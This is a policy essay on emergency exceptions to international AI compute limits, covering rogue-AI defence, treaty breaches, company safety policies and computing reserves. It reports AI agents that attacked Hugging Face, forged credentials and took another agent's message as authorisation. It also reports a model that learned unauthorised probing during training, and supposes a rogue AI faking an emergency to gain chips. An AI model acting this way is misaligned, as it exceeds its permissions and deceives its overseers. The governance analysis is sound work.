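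These programmes are exceptions too, but to a company's rules on who may use a model and for what. They gave defenders much stronger tools without anyone having to exceed a compute limit, because the models already existed. But access can come too late, and an emergency exception would have the same weakness. Hugging Face got into OpenAI's programme only after containing the attack, and it now advises other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack.

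### When defenders would need a stronger model

A limit that works also restrains the rogue AI, which could have gained its abilities in several ways. A company might have trained it before the agreement, in which case defenders may have equally good models from the same period. A state or company might have secretly trained it above the limit, in which case the problem is largely how to detect and respond to violations. Or the AI might have improved itself on chips it had taken over. Automatic enforcement would prevent much of that, but older chips without guarantee processors could still run any workload.

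A rogue AI could also be stronger than the defenders' models without using more compute. OpenAI's research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same size. Defenders facing such an AI would lack its training method, and permission to use more chips would be a poor substitute. The July agents also gained strength by spending an unusually large amount of compute on reasoning, sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. Defenders can do all of this with existing models under a limit on training.

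A rogue AI might still be more capable than every permitted model and find flaws that they miss. Even then, defenders would not need to match it if they could make its targets hard enough to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure in this way, even from an AI system far more capable than people. The essay adds that such protection would also work against hostile states and criminals. But hardening is difficult, as the title says, and nobody knows whether it is achievable. The possibility therefore weakens the claim that defenders need an equally capable AI, but doesn't refute it.

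How much extra compute defenders would need to train a model equal to the rogue AI depends on the ceiling. If they trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take 29 days. It would use 100 times the compute that Scher and colleagues allow and 10 times what Al Ramiah and colleagues allow. The other two plans would allow the run with a licence, but the speed limit of Miotti and colleagues would stretch it to almost four months.

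Training a new model for defence could take too long to be useful. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days, so a model that took 29 days to train, plus time for testing, would have arrived weeks after it ended. If a conflict with a rogue AI went on for months, the new model could arrive in time, but the parties would also have weeks to amend the limit, and the chips themselves would add almost no delay.

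An exception would therefore help in a fairly narrow range of cases, in which the conflict lasts longer than the training run but the amendment takes longer still. Such cases are plausible, because an amendment may need the consent of several legislatures, and one government may delay it to extract a concession on something else. A defensive exception agreed in advance would save that time if its own procedure were faster.

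### Cutting compute as the defence

Some writers would instead respond to a rogue AI by reducing everybody's computing power. Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare. He proposes this in *d/acc* in case legal liability proves too weak to prevent a disaster. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless international bodies signed a single permission each week covering all of them.

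Buterin adds that a 10- to 100-fold cut could easily decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast-moving conflict with the people trying to stop it, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology. A rogue AI with a tenth of the chips can also run only a tenth as many copies, or reason for a tenth as long, while its human opponents lose some of their tools but can still think and act. Buterin gives no model of the conflict, so his figure is an informed guess.

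A cut of this size would reduce the number of copies a rogue AI could run, but would not eliminate it. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on three H100s. If 99 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips stopped, the other 200,000 could still hold more than 60,000 copies. Buterin calls the measure a stopgap because he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

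The cut would also affect defenders. Hugging Face's responders used AI running on their own machines, and a universal stop would have switched off any industrial chips in them. Buterin accepts this deliberately, because governments can't quietly exempt their armed forces if no one can authorise a single device without authorising all of them. The same restriction prevents an exception for defenders.

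*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes a plan in which governments act only after a disaster. They first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute, under which chips either stay off or run only approved workloads. If the approved workloads included searching logs and checking software, defenders could keep working while the rogue AI lost most of its chips.

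An appendix to the paper lists measures for the emergency itself:

- **Tracing:** Investigators find the hardware on which the rogue AI is running, for example through its internet addresses.
- **Slowing its spread:** Cloud providers, banks and online job markets check that their customers are real people. Experts look for security flaws in advance, and public campaigns urge people not to cooperate with the AI system.
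- **Last-resort shutdown:** If the AI system has spread widely, governments consider switching off parts of the power grid, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or using cyber weapons.
- **Circuit breakers:** Power grids, stock markets and supply chains have fail-safes that keep one failure from causing others.

None of these measures involves training a stronger model, although Barnett and colleagues present the list only as a start. They consider shutdown fairly simple if the AI system is still confined to data centres. In the July incident, which was of this kind, OpenAI stopped the test runs, took the research model out of service and encrypted it. If copies are running on personal computers around the world, tracing them may be practically impossible, and Barnett and colleagues do not know whether any shutdown would work.

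*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, examines that worse case. It assumes an AI system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers three responses that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, or releasing a specialised AI tool against the rogue AI. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* describes this tool as a hunter sent to destroy the rogue AI.

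RAND found none of these options reliable. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that each involves huge uncertainty, catastrophic side effects and severe practical obstacles. The pulse would destroy hospital equipment and the defenders' computers along with the target. The internet has no central switch because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. The hunter is the option closest to what a defensive exception would support, so RAND's finding also counts against the exception. More compute might produce a better hunter, but it would not ensure that the hunter found every copy or left other systems unharmed.

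AI companies have moved towards stopping suspect activity as their first response. Under the rules that OpenAI adopted after July, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants these shutdowns to become fully automatic. Stopping an AI is far easier for a company that controls the machines than for a government facing an AI on other people's computers. But stopping a rogue AI while it is still in one place needs no additional compute, and every later response is harder.

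### An unsafe defender

A model trained under a defensive exception would have much in common with the model that attacked Hugging Face. It would have to be excellent at finding security flaws, handle attack code without refusing, and keep working when a task looked impossible. If it were meant to hunt a rogue AI across the internet, it would also need to act on computers its operators did not own.

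OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model. As the run went on, the model tried more often to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and exchange messages with other agents without permission. Training rewarded some of this behaviour, which strengthened it. A defensive model could pick up the same habits during the run that the exception allowed, before anybody used it against a rogue AI.

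When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions that normally surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company had left out these safeguards in July because it wanted to measure what the models could do and trusted the test environment to contain them. A team racing to stop a rogue AI would be under more pressure to take such shortcuts and would have less time to look for warning signs.

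Whether the risk is worth taking depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the defenders lose without the new model, *q* the chance that they lose with it, and *r* the chance that the new model itself escapes control and does comparable harm although the first threat has been beaten. The exception reduces the total risk only if

q + (1 − q) × r < p

Suppose the new model halves the chance of defeat from 20 to 10 per cent, but has a 15 per cent chance (*r*) of going wrong itself. The total risk is then 23.5 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent without the model. If *r* is 5 per cent, the total falls to 14.5 per cent and the exception is worthwhile. Nobody can estimate these numbers with any confidence today. But a very dangerous rogue AI does not by itself justify building a very dangerous model to defend against it, so an approver can still ask the applicants for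 their estimate of *r* and the tests behind it.

OpenAI responded cautiously to the incident. It paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. But OpenAI was not fighting a rogue AI, and a government that was fighting one might decide differently.

### A fabricated emergency

A rogue AI might want an emergency exception to be granted. If a compute limit is keeping it from training a successor or running more copies of itself, it could stage an attack, or forge evidence of one, to get the approvers to unlock chips. It would then have to gain access to those chips or influence the training run on them. No known AI system has tried this, but parts of the plan have precedents in the July incident.

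Hugging Face's responders had to separate the real effects of the attack from decoys. The agents also forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services. A well-protected approver's key would be much harder to steal or imitate, but an attacker who managed it could open any exception that requires only that key's signature.

One of the agents was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated because it recognised that the company was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. If approvers let AI agents sift the evidence or prepare the decision, they could pass on the same mistake of treating another agent's message as authorisation. A forged emergency would naturally come with a short deadline too.

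Identifying who is behind an attack also takes time. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running it. OpenAI made the connection only four days later. Participants in a RAND exercise faced a similar problem when they played the American president's security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies proper attribution as a key need in shaping an international response.

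In the first week, approvers may be unable to tell whether an attack is real or staged, or whether it comes from a rogue AI, a criminal group or a hostile government. If early suspicion were enough to unlock extra compute, anyone, including a rogue AI, could gain compute by staging a convincing attack. A rogue AI would have much less reason to fake an emergency if early suspicion led to a cut in compute instead, because it would lose chips along with everyone else. It could still gain if it had hardware that the shutdown didn't reach, because the defenders' machines would be switched off while its own kept running.

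## Exceptions for matching a rival that breaks the limit

Governments may want a defensive exception against one another as well as against a rogue AI. If one state escapes the limit and trains much larger models, states whose chips still enforce it could fall behind in weapons design or cyber operations. A matching exception would let them exceed the limit until the rival complies again. Hugging Face could contain a stronger attacker with a weaker model, but better security practice does not give a state that fears losing a contest for power the parity it wants.

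### When one state escapes the limit

In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state begins by secretly searching for a flaw in the guarantee processor. Tampering with each chip by hand would be slow and give others time to notice, but a software flaw could let the state free a very large number of chips from the limit almost at once. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, a million H100s, about a twentieth of the world's frontier AI chips, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. That run would be a thousand times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

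The state can then use its veto as an approver to stop the others from raising their own limit. Aarne and Petrie would require a majority of approvers, or even just one, to extend the old ruleset. An extension would keep the other states' chips running, but under the old limit.

A supermajority vote would solve this problem. If five states had one vote each and a new ruleset needed four, four states could free themselves from the limit over the objection of a cheating fifth. But four states could also adopt rules that harmed a fifth that had done nothing wrong, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only it used. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. A veto would protect an honest state from the others, but it would also let a cheating state keep the others bound by the limit.

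They write that even the possibility of falling so far behind could make automatic enforcement unacceptable to many key states. This is probably the best argument for a matching exception. States might refuse to join without one, even if nobody ever had to use it.

A matching exception that takes effect quickly would recreate a danger that the chip limits were supposed to prevent. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, every party keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a single breach could set off a very rapid race to use them. However, the exception may not have to take effect very quickly. Aarne and Petrie also consider whether a state could gain a decisive advantage before its rivals reacted. They conclude that if the rivals noticed the breach almost immediately, the state would have perhaps a few hours, and gaining such an advantage in that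 time does not currently seem plausible. Rivals with detection that good can spend days examining the evidence, and if a breach has gone unnoticed for months, they have already lost far more time than a quick decision could save.

### Suspending a treaty after a breach

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already covers this situation. It applies when a party commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Training at ten times the agreed limit would surely qualify, but a one per cent overrun caused by a counting error probably would not.

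If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. If there are more, Article 60 provides three remedies:

- The other parties may unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator alone or for everybody.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

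Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example of the third remedy, and a compute limit is similar. A state cannot suspend the limit towards the violator alone, because a larger model would change that state's position towards everyone.

Article 60 requires unanimity only among the parties other than the violator, but in the basic flexHEG scheme the violator's signature still counts. A government could therefore have the legal right to exceed the limit while its chips continued to enforce it. A party must also give three months' notice before it suspends a treaty, except in cases of special urgency.

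A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, so negotiators can write their own rule. If the limits are enforced automatically, they would also have to build that rule into the chips. For example, the chips could accept a higher limit once all approvers but one have signed. A cheating state could then no longer veto the increase, but, as with the supermajority vote, the other approvers could act together against an innocent state.

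A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and its end illustrates how suspension can work between rivals. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. It tried for more than four years to bring Russia back into compliance, then suspended its own obligations in February 2019. Russia denied the charge, accused the United States of violations and suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended that August, and about two weeks later the United States tested a missile of the banned range. America's NATO allies accepted the accusation against Russia. But American officials had also complained that the treaty left China, which was not a party, free to build such missiles, so the United States may have welcomed its release from the treaty even if its accusation was true.

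In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests a simpler arrangement in which the United States would pause on its own and lift the pause if others refused to comply. An open refusal would be enough, without proof of a breach, and the threat of lifting the pause would give other governments a reason to cooperate. The arrangement works only while the United States can lift its pause alone, so the threat would lose much of its force if the pause were built into chips that needed several states' signatures.

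### How AI companies wrote the same clause for themselves

The closest precedent in AI is companies' own safety policies. These policies allow a company to train or release a dangerous model only with adequate safeguards, and their drafters had to decide what would happen if a competitor did not accept this condition.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. A clause let it loosen these restrictions substantially, but only in an extreme emergency. The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as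 far as possible.

An ordinary competitor did not meet this description. Anthropic said in a footnote that it would measure the risk of its own models without counting the effects of other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The next versions softened this position. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the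 overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a reckless competitor raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

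Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good. This slightly overstates the change. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, but it explained in April that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate.

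Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, sets out the reasoning. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the industry recommendations if others do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it relaxed its commitment in advance.

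What remains is a short appendix of promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety and delay development until it does.
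- If a competitor introduces a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither promise to delay applies until then.

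Anthropic's policy has reversed the burden of proof since 2023. Under the first version, Anthropic needed a compelling case against a bad actor before it could loosen its rules, so the rules stayed in place when a rival's behaviour was in doubt. The current promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has good evidence that competitors are either far behind or safe. If Anthropic is level with a rival and cannot tell how careful that rival is, none of these promises applies. States often know little about each other's AI projects, so a treaty clause drafted this way would leave them unbound most of the time.

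Anthropic did add some procedural requirements. If it judges that the whole industry poses a high danger and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission.

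Critics worried more about the precedent than the procedure. In his 1 April blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rules. But he argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that abandoning them makes it harder to build trust between companies and between companies and governments. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, disagrees and regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can rewrite the new policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. He cites Peter Wildeford's test, which holds that voluntary self-regulation has largely failed if Anthropic, even while ahead, does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone.

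Anthropic's later conduct offers some support to both sides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he still wanted the industry to slow down. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no safety incident had forced it to. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. So a company with no binding promise held back on its own, but for much less time than it recommended.

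These policies are limited as evidence about treaties because each company wrote its own rules and could change them. Anthropic's board can amend its policy after consulting the trust, and the company issued nine versions in less than three years. Chips never enforced any of these policies. Under automatic enforcement, several governments would have to sign any comparable change, which should slow it down considerably. The policies are better evidence of what drafters do when they fear a competitor. In two and a half years, Anthropic went from an exception for cases where a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe to a rule that binds the company only if its rivals are behind or behaving well. Such wording can also spread into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in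 California, New York and the European Union.

### Three responses to a proven breach

Suppose a state has trained a model with 10^25 FLOP under a limit of 10^24. Proving this to the other parties may be the hardest part. If they accept the proof, they could lift the limit for everyone, let the injured party exceed it to catch up, or keep the limit and act against the violator. Each choice also affects how eagerly states will accuse one another in future.

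**Releasing everyone** from the limit is the response Aarne and Petrie assume in their model of the agreement, where one side abandons the limit once the other is found to have broken it. The prospect of this may deter a state that fears an unrestricted race. But if a breach happens anyway, the response ends the agreement and removes its protection from every party, including those not involved in the dispute.

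A clause of this type also gives states a strong incentive to accuse each other of cheating. Any state that regrets joining can leave without breaking the rules if it proves that another state cheated, and the state with the most chips gains the most from leaving. It doesn't have to invent a violation, because it can treat a minor one as major. The clause would therefore need at least the distinction in Article 60 between a material breach and a lesser one.

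**One option is to release only the injured party from the limit**, and only up to the violator's level. This resembles OpenAI's clause, under which a competitor's lower standard limits how far OpenAI may relax its own. In the example, the approvers would sign one training run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about three days on 100,000 H100s. The violator would lose its advantage in computing power, and nobody would be allowed to go further than it did.

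It is hard to determine how much compute the violator used, because its chips no longer record their use accurately. If investigators conclude that it freed between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s from the limit for 30 days, it could have used anywhere from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The injured state has an incentive to argue for the higher figure. If the approvers accept that figure but the lower one was correct, the injured state would be allowed to train with ten times as much compute as the violator used, which would give the violator an excuse for its next run.

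Delay causes a similar error. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that is right, an injured state that uses the full 10^25 FLOP a year later will train a more capable model than the violator's original one. The permitted amount should therefore shrink with time.

It is also unclear which states count as injured, since a breach by one affects the security of all the others. If five of them each received a grant to match it, the world would have six models above the limit instead of one, and each could escape human control. A state gains less by accusing a rival here than under a general release, because it gets only a single run of limited size. But it still gets compute, and it gets more if it exaggerates the breach.

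**Keeping the limit and acting against the violator** avoids adding to the number of dangerous models. The other states could demand inspections, impose sanctions or stop supplying chips and the machines that make them. Cutting off these supplies could be powerful, since Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Withholding the operating licences that some flexHEG designs would require looks less promising. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, to prevent abuse, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. A violator in that group could then license its own chips, and any chips it had already freed from the limit would not need a licence.

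Repairing the agreement is realistic after a small violation. In Aarne and Petrie's model, cooperation can recover if the violator has not gained too large an advantage. They add that in practice, the discovery of a hidden data centre would make everybody wonder how many others existed, and the violator might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a while to restore trust. After a large violation, sanctions do not take away an AI model that already exists. The other states would have to make the violator delete it or stop using it, and a powerful state might refuse.

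If the response to a violation is sanctions, the accuser receives no extra compute, so a government that only wants to escape the limit has no reason to make a false claim. It may still make one to damage a rival. Governments are more likely to leave a real violation unreported, because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a government with valuable trade at stake may prefer not to look closely at the evidence.

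These incentives favour acting against the violator first and allowing a matching run only as a last resort. Granting one would make sense only if the violator kept using the forbidden model despite that pressure and the injured state could explain what a model of equal size would protect it from. A state that wanted more compute would therefore first have to support, and help pay for, a serious attempt to make the violator comply.

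## Meeting urgent needs without an exception

Much of the urgent work in a pandemic or a cyberattack needs no exception if the people who draft the limit have planned for it. They can permit safe kinds of computation in advance and agree on a fast way to change the limit for everyone. Governments and laboratories can also prepare models and chips before an emergency. These measures have drawbacks, but they mostly spare approvers from judging under pressure whether one applicant's emergency is real.

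### Permitting safe work in advance

With flexHEG chips, the advance permission would be in the baseline ruleset, which applies when a chip's current ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie propose that it allow two kinds of computation. A chip that can confirm it belongs to a small cluster with a slow network connection could run anything. A chip in a cluster of any size could also run workloads that a designated authority has approved at some point, such as inference on a model the authority has found safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because the approvers can't take these uses away by refusing to sign a new ruleset.

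They suggest giving the small clusters about as much computing power as malicious people could get anyway, but give no number. Scher and colleagues set a similar limit for unmonitored chips, allowing up to 16 H100s. They count separate groups of chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together or exchange more than 25 gigabits a second.

A cluster of sixteen H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could process about 2.8 billion tokens a day with a 100-billion-parameter model. Four such clusters could in principle serve the 10,000 heavy users in the pandemic estimate. Training would be slower, with one cluster taking 13 days to adapt a model the size of Evo 2 to a million virus genomes, compared with two and a half hours on 2,000 chips.

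A chip can measure the size of a workload, but the workload's purpose is much harder to detect. ProtBERT, a model of proteins, has the same design as BERT, a model of English text, so training either one involves the same kinds of multiplication. Enforcing a rule that allowed large protein models but not large language models would require examining the training data, and a developer could disguise English text by encoding it in the letters that stand for amino acids. Aarne and Petrie explain that to enforce such rules by itself, a chip would need a program that could tell whether any given computation was dangerous, which may be impossible.

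A signature avoids this problem because the authority examines a particular model before signing it, and the chip only has to check that the file matches the signature. But under the baseline ruleset, approval is irrevocable, even if researchers discover two years later that an approved protein model helps people design toxins. A careful authority would therefore approve few models. A signature on a finished model also wouldn't let a laboratory train it further on a new virus, because further training produces a different model.

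Another drawback is that security holes in the baseline could be permanent. Petrie and Aarne note that nobody could repair a flaw in a fallback version unless the chips' users cooperated. An owner who wanted to exploit the flaw could let the current ruleset expire. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early flexHEG chips. Without one, those chips might lock completely when their ruleset expired.

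In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, officials give the advance permission. The treaty's technical body may grant a presumption of approval to some activities, including medical technology, for runs that would otherwise need the inspectors' written consent. It also agrees before each run which small changes the developer may make during it. A public laboratory could submit its training code years before an outbreak and ask the body to add its methods to the list of approved techniques. In an emergency, the inspectors would then have little to check except the new data. But if the laboratory invented a method during the emergency, it would have to wait for the body to add that method to the list.

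Aarne and Petrie also consider starting with a very strict limit and loosening it for one type of workload at a time. In their scenario, governments are convinced after a serious incident that advanced AI is dangerous, but don't know how dangerous. The first ruleset would ban all workloads above a moderate number of operations, and later versions would add permissions, including for important non-AI work. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, because the rules can only become looser. Each new version would give owners more options, so they would install it voluntarily and the rulesets would not need expiry dates.

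A ratchet would be hardest on emergency responders at the beginning, when the list of permitted workloads was short. A large molecular simulation might be banned only because nobody had added simulations to the list yet. Responders could run much of the blocked work on older chips, since almost none of the world's AI chips would have the restrictions at first. A ratchet is also unsuitable for temporary permissions, because if the approvers loosened the rules for a pandemic, owners could keep the looser version permanently.

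### Models and chips kept ready

Most of the proposed ceilings restrict training, so responders can use any suitable model that already exists. The laboratories in the pandemic example could train a model with 10^24 FLOP, half of what they wanted, in about two weeks on their 2,000 H100s. They could do this in a year without an emergency, when a slow approval would do no harm. Once the new virus appeared, they could adapt the model to a million genomes with about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. This is below the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' plan, so they could start the same day without asking anyone.

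A stored model gradually falls behind. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years newer methods could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP while using a ninth of the compute. Training a replacement would occupy the laboratories' cluster for two weeks each year, which seems acceptable.

Governments could also have developers train larger models before the limit took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and under their draft, people could keep running them. But if negotiators announced a deadline for such training runs, every developer would have a reason to rush its largest models, including the general-purpose ones that the limit was meant to prevent.

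A stored model that can predict dangerous mutations or find security flaws could be stolen. Petrie and colleagues describe controlled deployment, in which a flexHEG chip encrypts a model so that only specified other chips can run it, and only with its safeguards in place. A government could store a defensive model this way and let only approved responders' chips run it. It would have to choose those chips carefully, because the model would be useless if they were unavailable when it was needed.

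Responders also need chips, and the United States has considered keeping some ready. In 2021, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published a blueprint titled *National Strategic Computing Reserve*. It proposed a coalition of computer owners and experts that the government could mobilise quickly in any national emergency. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSTC releases blueprint for COVID-inspired National Strategic Computing Reserve* compares the reserve to the US Merchant Marine, the civilian fleet that carries military supplies in wartime.

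The proposal grew out of the COVID-19 computing consortium, whose members had improvised. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the consortium's experience showed that researchers need software, data, expert help and a procedure for getting access, as well as powerful computers. The consortium set up its procedure quickly only because it could borrow the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing proposals. The council concluded that agreements negotiated in advance, particularly with health agencies and hospitals, would have sped up the response. It also wanted the reserve to support confidential work such as cybersecurity, which the consortium could not support.

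Improvising also delayed unrelated research, because the consortium diverted computers from their usual users. The council worried about the effect on the country's long-term competitiveness.

The reserve seems to have remained mostly a plan. NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, lists a pilot office for it whose members include the Army, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The office's stated task is to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. Its listed activities are a December 2024 report on a tabletop exercise and a March 2025 workshop. It does not claim to have computers on standby.

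A reserve large enough for the pandemic example would not be very expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 2,000 would cost roughly $62 million, not counting the building and electricity. The chips could be in everyday use, as long as their users accept that they may have to stop at short notice. If the chips are in the wrong place in an emergency, the draft treaty lets a party move them and report it as soon as practicable, instead of giving the 14 days' notice normally required.

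A reserve does not allow the laboratories to exceed the limit. With twice as many chips, they would finish a permitted run in half the time, but the same limit would apply.

### Changing the limit for everyone

If the ceiling itself is the obstacle, the parties can raise it for all of them. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the director-general, who heads the technical body, may change the training thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and both must agree. They also appoint the director-general and can dismiss them. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

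They probably had stricter thresholds in mind, since one of their main worries is that better methods will make smaller training runs dangerous. But the wording also covers looser ones, and a director-general might well regard a pandemic as a security risk.

Thirty days is barely enough for the run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes 29 days on 2,000 H100s if nothing goes wrong. If the inspectors took two days to approve it, the run would miss the deadline. With 4,000 chips, the run would take about 15 days and leave time for delays, so a computing reserve would make this procedure much more useful.

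A general increase has a political advantage over an exception because the approvers don't have to choose whom to favour, and no state gets a permission that its rivals lack. But everyone else can use the higher ceiling too. In 30 days, the owner of 100,000 H100s could train about 50 models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would still have to approve each run, but chips that checked only the number of operations would allow them all. The models would still exist after the ceiling came down again.

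Every approver must sign a new ruleset for flexHEG chips, so the limit can rise only as quickly as the most cautious approver allows. Lowering it again may be harder, because some of the approvers can keep extending the looser ruleset, while restoring the old limit needs every signature. The approvers could avoid this problem if the looser ruleset included a date on which the old limit returns. Extending the ruleset after that date would then prolong only the old limit.

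Raising the ceiling for everyone makes sense when the urgent project exceeds it only slightly. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP and a defensive run needed 10^26, the parties would have to raise the ceiling a hundredfold for everyone, and the agreement would then restrict little.

### The case for allowing no exceptions

Buterin's plan for cutting the world's compute in a crisis deliberately rules out exceptions, since each weekly permission works for every industrial AI chip or for none. In *d/acc*, he proposes that three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign each permission. He adds that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would make it difficult for the three bodies to secretly give a favoured user permission.

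Buterin designed the rule this way because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He argues that a government's safety rules exempt its own military by default, along with the companies that work closely with it. If a law merely orders data centres to shut down, officials can exempt one user and then another. His rule also treats all countries equally, unlike export controls, which he criticises for assuming that one's own side can be trusted.

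Powerful institutions could capture any procedure that unlocks some chips and not others, so his concern applies to every exception. But his remedy also takes compute away from people who have nothing to do with the danger, because the signatures would switch off whole chips, not just large training runs.

Even a 99 per cent cut would seem at first to leave plenty of compute. About 202,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would still run, a hundred times the 2,000 in the pandemic example.

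However, nobody would choose which one per cent of chips kept working. They would be chips without the signature check, such as older models and consumer hardware, or chips whose owners had defeated it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier chips have no known owner, so the remaining one per cent could all be chips that no government could find. Even if the cut fell evenly on every data centre, the laboratories would keep only 20 of their 2,000 chips, and their 29-day run would take almost eight years.

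The three bodies could restore power for the emergency, but they would have to restore it for everyone. A 30-day run would need five weekly permissions. If the world's frontier chips were all as fast as an H100, they could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in 30 days, ten thousand times what the laboratories needed. If the bodies had ordered the cut to stop a rogue AI, restoring power would also give the AI its chips back.

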